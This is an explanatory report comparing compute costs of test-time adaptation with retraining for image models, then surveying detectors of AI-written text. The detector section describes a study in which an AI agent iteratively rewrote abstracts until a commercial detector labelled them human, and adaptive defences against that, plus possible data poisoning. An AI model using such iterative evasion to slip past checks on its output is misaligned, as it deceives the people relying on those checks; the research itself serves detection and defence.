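Tent adds about 0.9 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-50 on the graphics card used in the *Tempora* tests, or about 25 GPU-hours for 100 million images.

The cost of one retraining can be estimated for the same card. A forward pass takes about 0.6 milliseconds per image, and a training step typically takes about three times as long. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and a standard training run goes through them about 90 times. These assumptions give rough figures:

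| Work on one graphics card | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Tent, extra time for 100 million images | 25 |
| Ordinary training | 58 |
| Training with AugMix | 170 |
| Adversarial training with ten attack steps | 640 |

Tent therefore uses less compute than one AugMix retraining until the system has processed about 700 million images. A single camera taking one image per second would reach that number in 22 years, while 1,000 cameras taking 30 images per second each would reach it in six and a half hours. Adapting only when conditions change would raise the break-even number. If the developer has to retrain every year, Tent uses less compute for any system that processes fewer than 700 million images a year.

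For a network this small, computing costs are unlikely to determine the choice. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, the two options cost $25 and $170, both less than a day's work by the engineer who would have to test either model. Collecting data and checking the results probably cost more than the computing in either case.

Across many phones, however, adapting takes more compute than retraining. If a million people each take 10,000 photographs a year, adapting on every photograph at the desktop card's speed would take 2,500 GPU-hours a year, about 15 times as much as one AugMix retraining. Phones are slower than the card, and adapting also drains their batteries and uses their memory. The developer can instead retrain once on a server and send everyone the same weights.

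A drone has a fixed amount of energy for each flight, so any energy used for adaptation must come from that supply. In the Raspberry Pi test, Tent made processing take 3.7 times as long. If a drone's battery allows an hour of computation, Tent could process only as many images as the frozen model does in 16 minutes. A model trained with AugMix for robustness uses no more energy per image than an ordinary one.

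Robustness that comes from a larger network requires more computation for every image. DINOv3 has about 7 billion weights and, in the ImageNet tests, divided each image into 1,024 patches. Applying the weights to every patch takes about 7 trillion multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for a ResNet-50. DINOv3 therefore needs over 1,500 times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50, whereas adapting the ResNet-50 with Tent takes only about 2.5 times as long as running it frozen. At two bytes per weight, DINOv3 also takes up 14 GB, too much for most phones. Developers can train a smaller network to imitate it, which reduces computation and memory use but may lose some of the robustness.

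### Text detectors and the people who evade them

Releasing software that detects AI-written text helps to shift the inputs it receives, because people can then keep rewriting AI text until it passes. The inputs also shift as new language models appear and people's own writing changes.

Developers can prepare a detector of AI-written text before deployment by training it on examples of evasion. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, studied 19 tools that rewrite AI text to look human, and trained a detector to recognise the results. According to *one pager brief on pangram labs*, which describes the company behind the commercial detector Pangram, such training raised the detection of disguised text from 73% to 94%. But the developer needs labelled examples of each new form of evasion, or a detector that generalises to it.

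In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested such a detector, Pangram, against an AI agent that repeatedly revised its instructions for rewriting scientific abstracts until Pangram classified the results as human writing. Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI text but only 27.0% of the rewritten abstracts, while the researchers' adaptive detector caught 93.3% of them.

The adaptive detector uses a stored set of human texts H and a batch U of unlabelled submissions. In its ideal form, it solves

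minimise P(f(x) = human) on U, subject to P(f(x) = human) = 1 on H

The detector labels as many submissions as possible as AI while still labelling all the stored human texts as human. Human submissions resemble the stored texts, so they keep the label "human". AI submissions differ from the stored texts in similar ways, because many people use the same few tools. A batch can reveal this common pattern, even though a single disguised text may be impossible to identify alone.

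The system keeps labelled human texts and trains a new detector on each batch, so it is not test-time adaptation in the strict sense. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Ren and colleagues also tested a form of test-time training in which the model keeps learning to fill in hidden words as texts arrive. This improved detection of disguised text without complete retraining.

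In three rounds of evasion and retraining, the agent found a way past the previous detector each time. In the final round, the conventionally trained detector caught 49.2% of AI-written sentences and the adaptive one caught 99%. The adaptive detector used unlabelled examples of the new evasion, and fresh data was essential because a version without those examples could also be evaded.

The results also imply that the adaptive detector wrongly flagged about one human sentence in ten as AI, which is a serious error rate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human and on AI text, was 94.4% in the final round. Its accuracy on AI text was 99%, so its accuracy on human text must have been about 90%. The conventional detector wrongly flagged about as many human sentences. Pangram flagged almost no human abstracts in the first test, but it judged whole abstracts, which is easier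 than judging single sentences.

New language models caused a similar problem even when nobody was trying to evade detection. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and in Ren and colleagues' test, Pangram identified only 34.0% of the model's abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written. Pangram reported 99.5% in its own test, possibly because it used different texts and instructions. An update in May improved the 34.0% result considerably, so a static detector can catch up, but in this case it took about two months.

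Changes in human writing are harder to track, because recent text from the internet can't be assumed to be human. Ren and colleagues simulated such changes by training detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and testing them on later ones, all written before AI text was common. By 2020, the conventional detector's accuracy on human sentences had fallen from 85.9% to 73.4%. A version of the adaptive detector that stored known AI text instead of human text stayed near 90%, though it was worse at catching AI text.

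Zewe (2026), in *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions*, suggests that teachers, publishers and employers could use the adaptive method. They would need enough submissions to form a useful batch, and a teacher with one suspicious essay would not have enough. Ren and colleagues warn that people could poison the unlabelled data.

No detector can work if AI text becomes indistinguishable from human text. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. At a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 60%. Long before that point, developers may have to pay writers for text they can verify as human, and Ren and colleagues note that such writing will differ from what people write unpaid.
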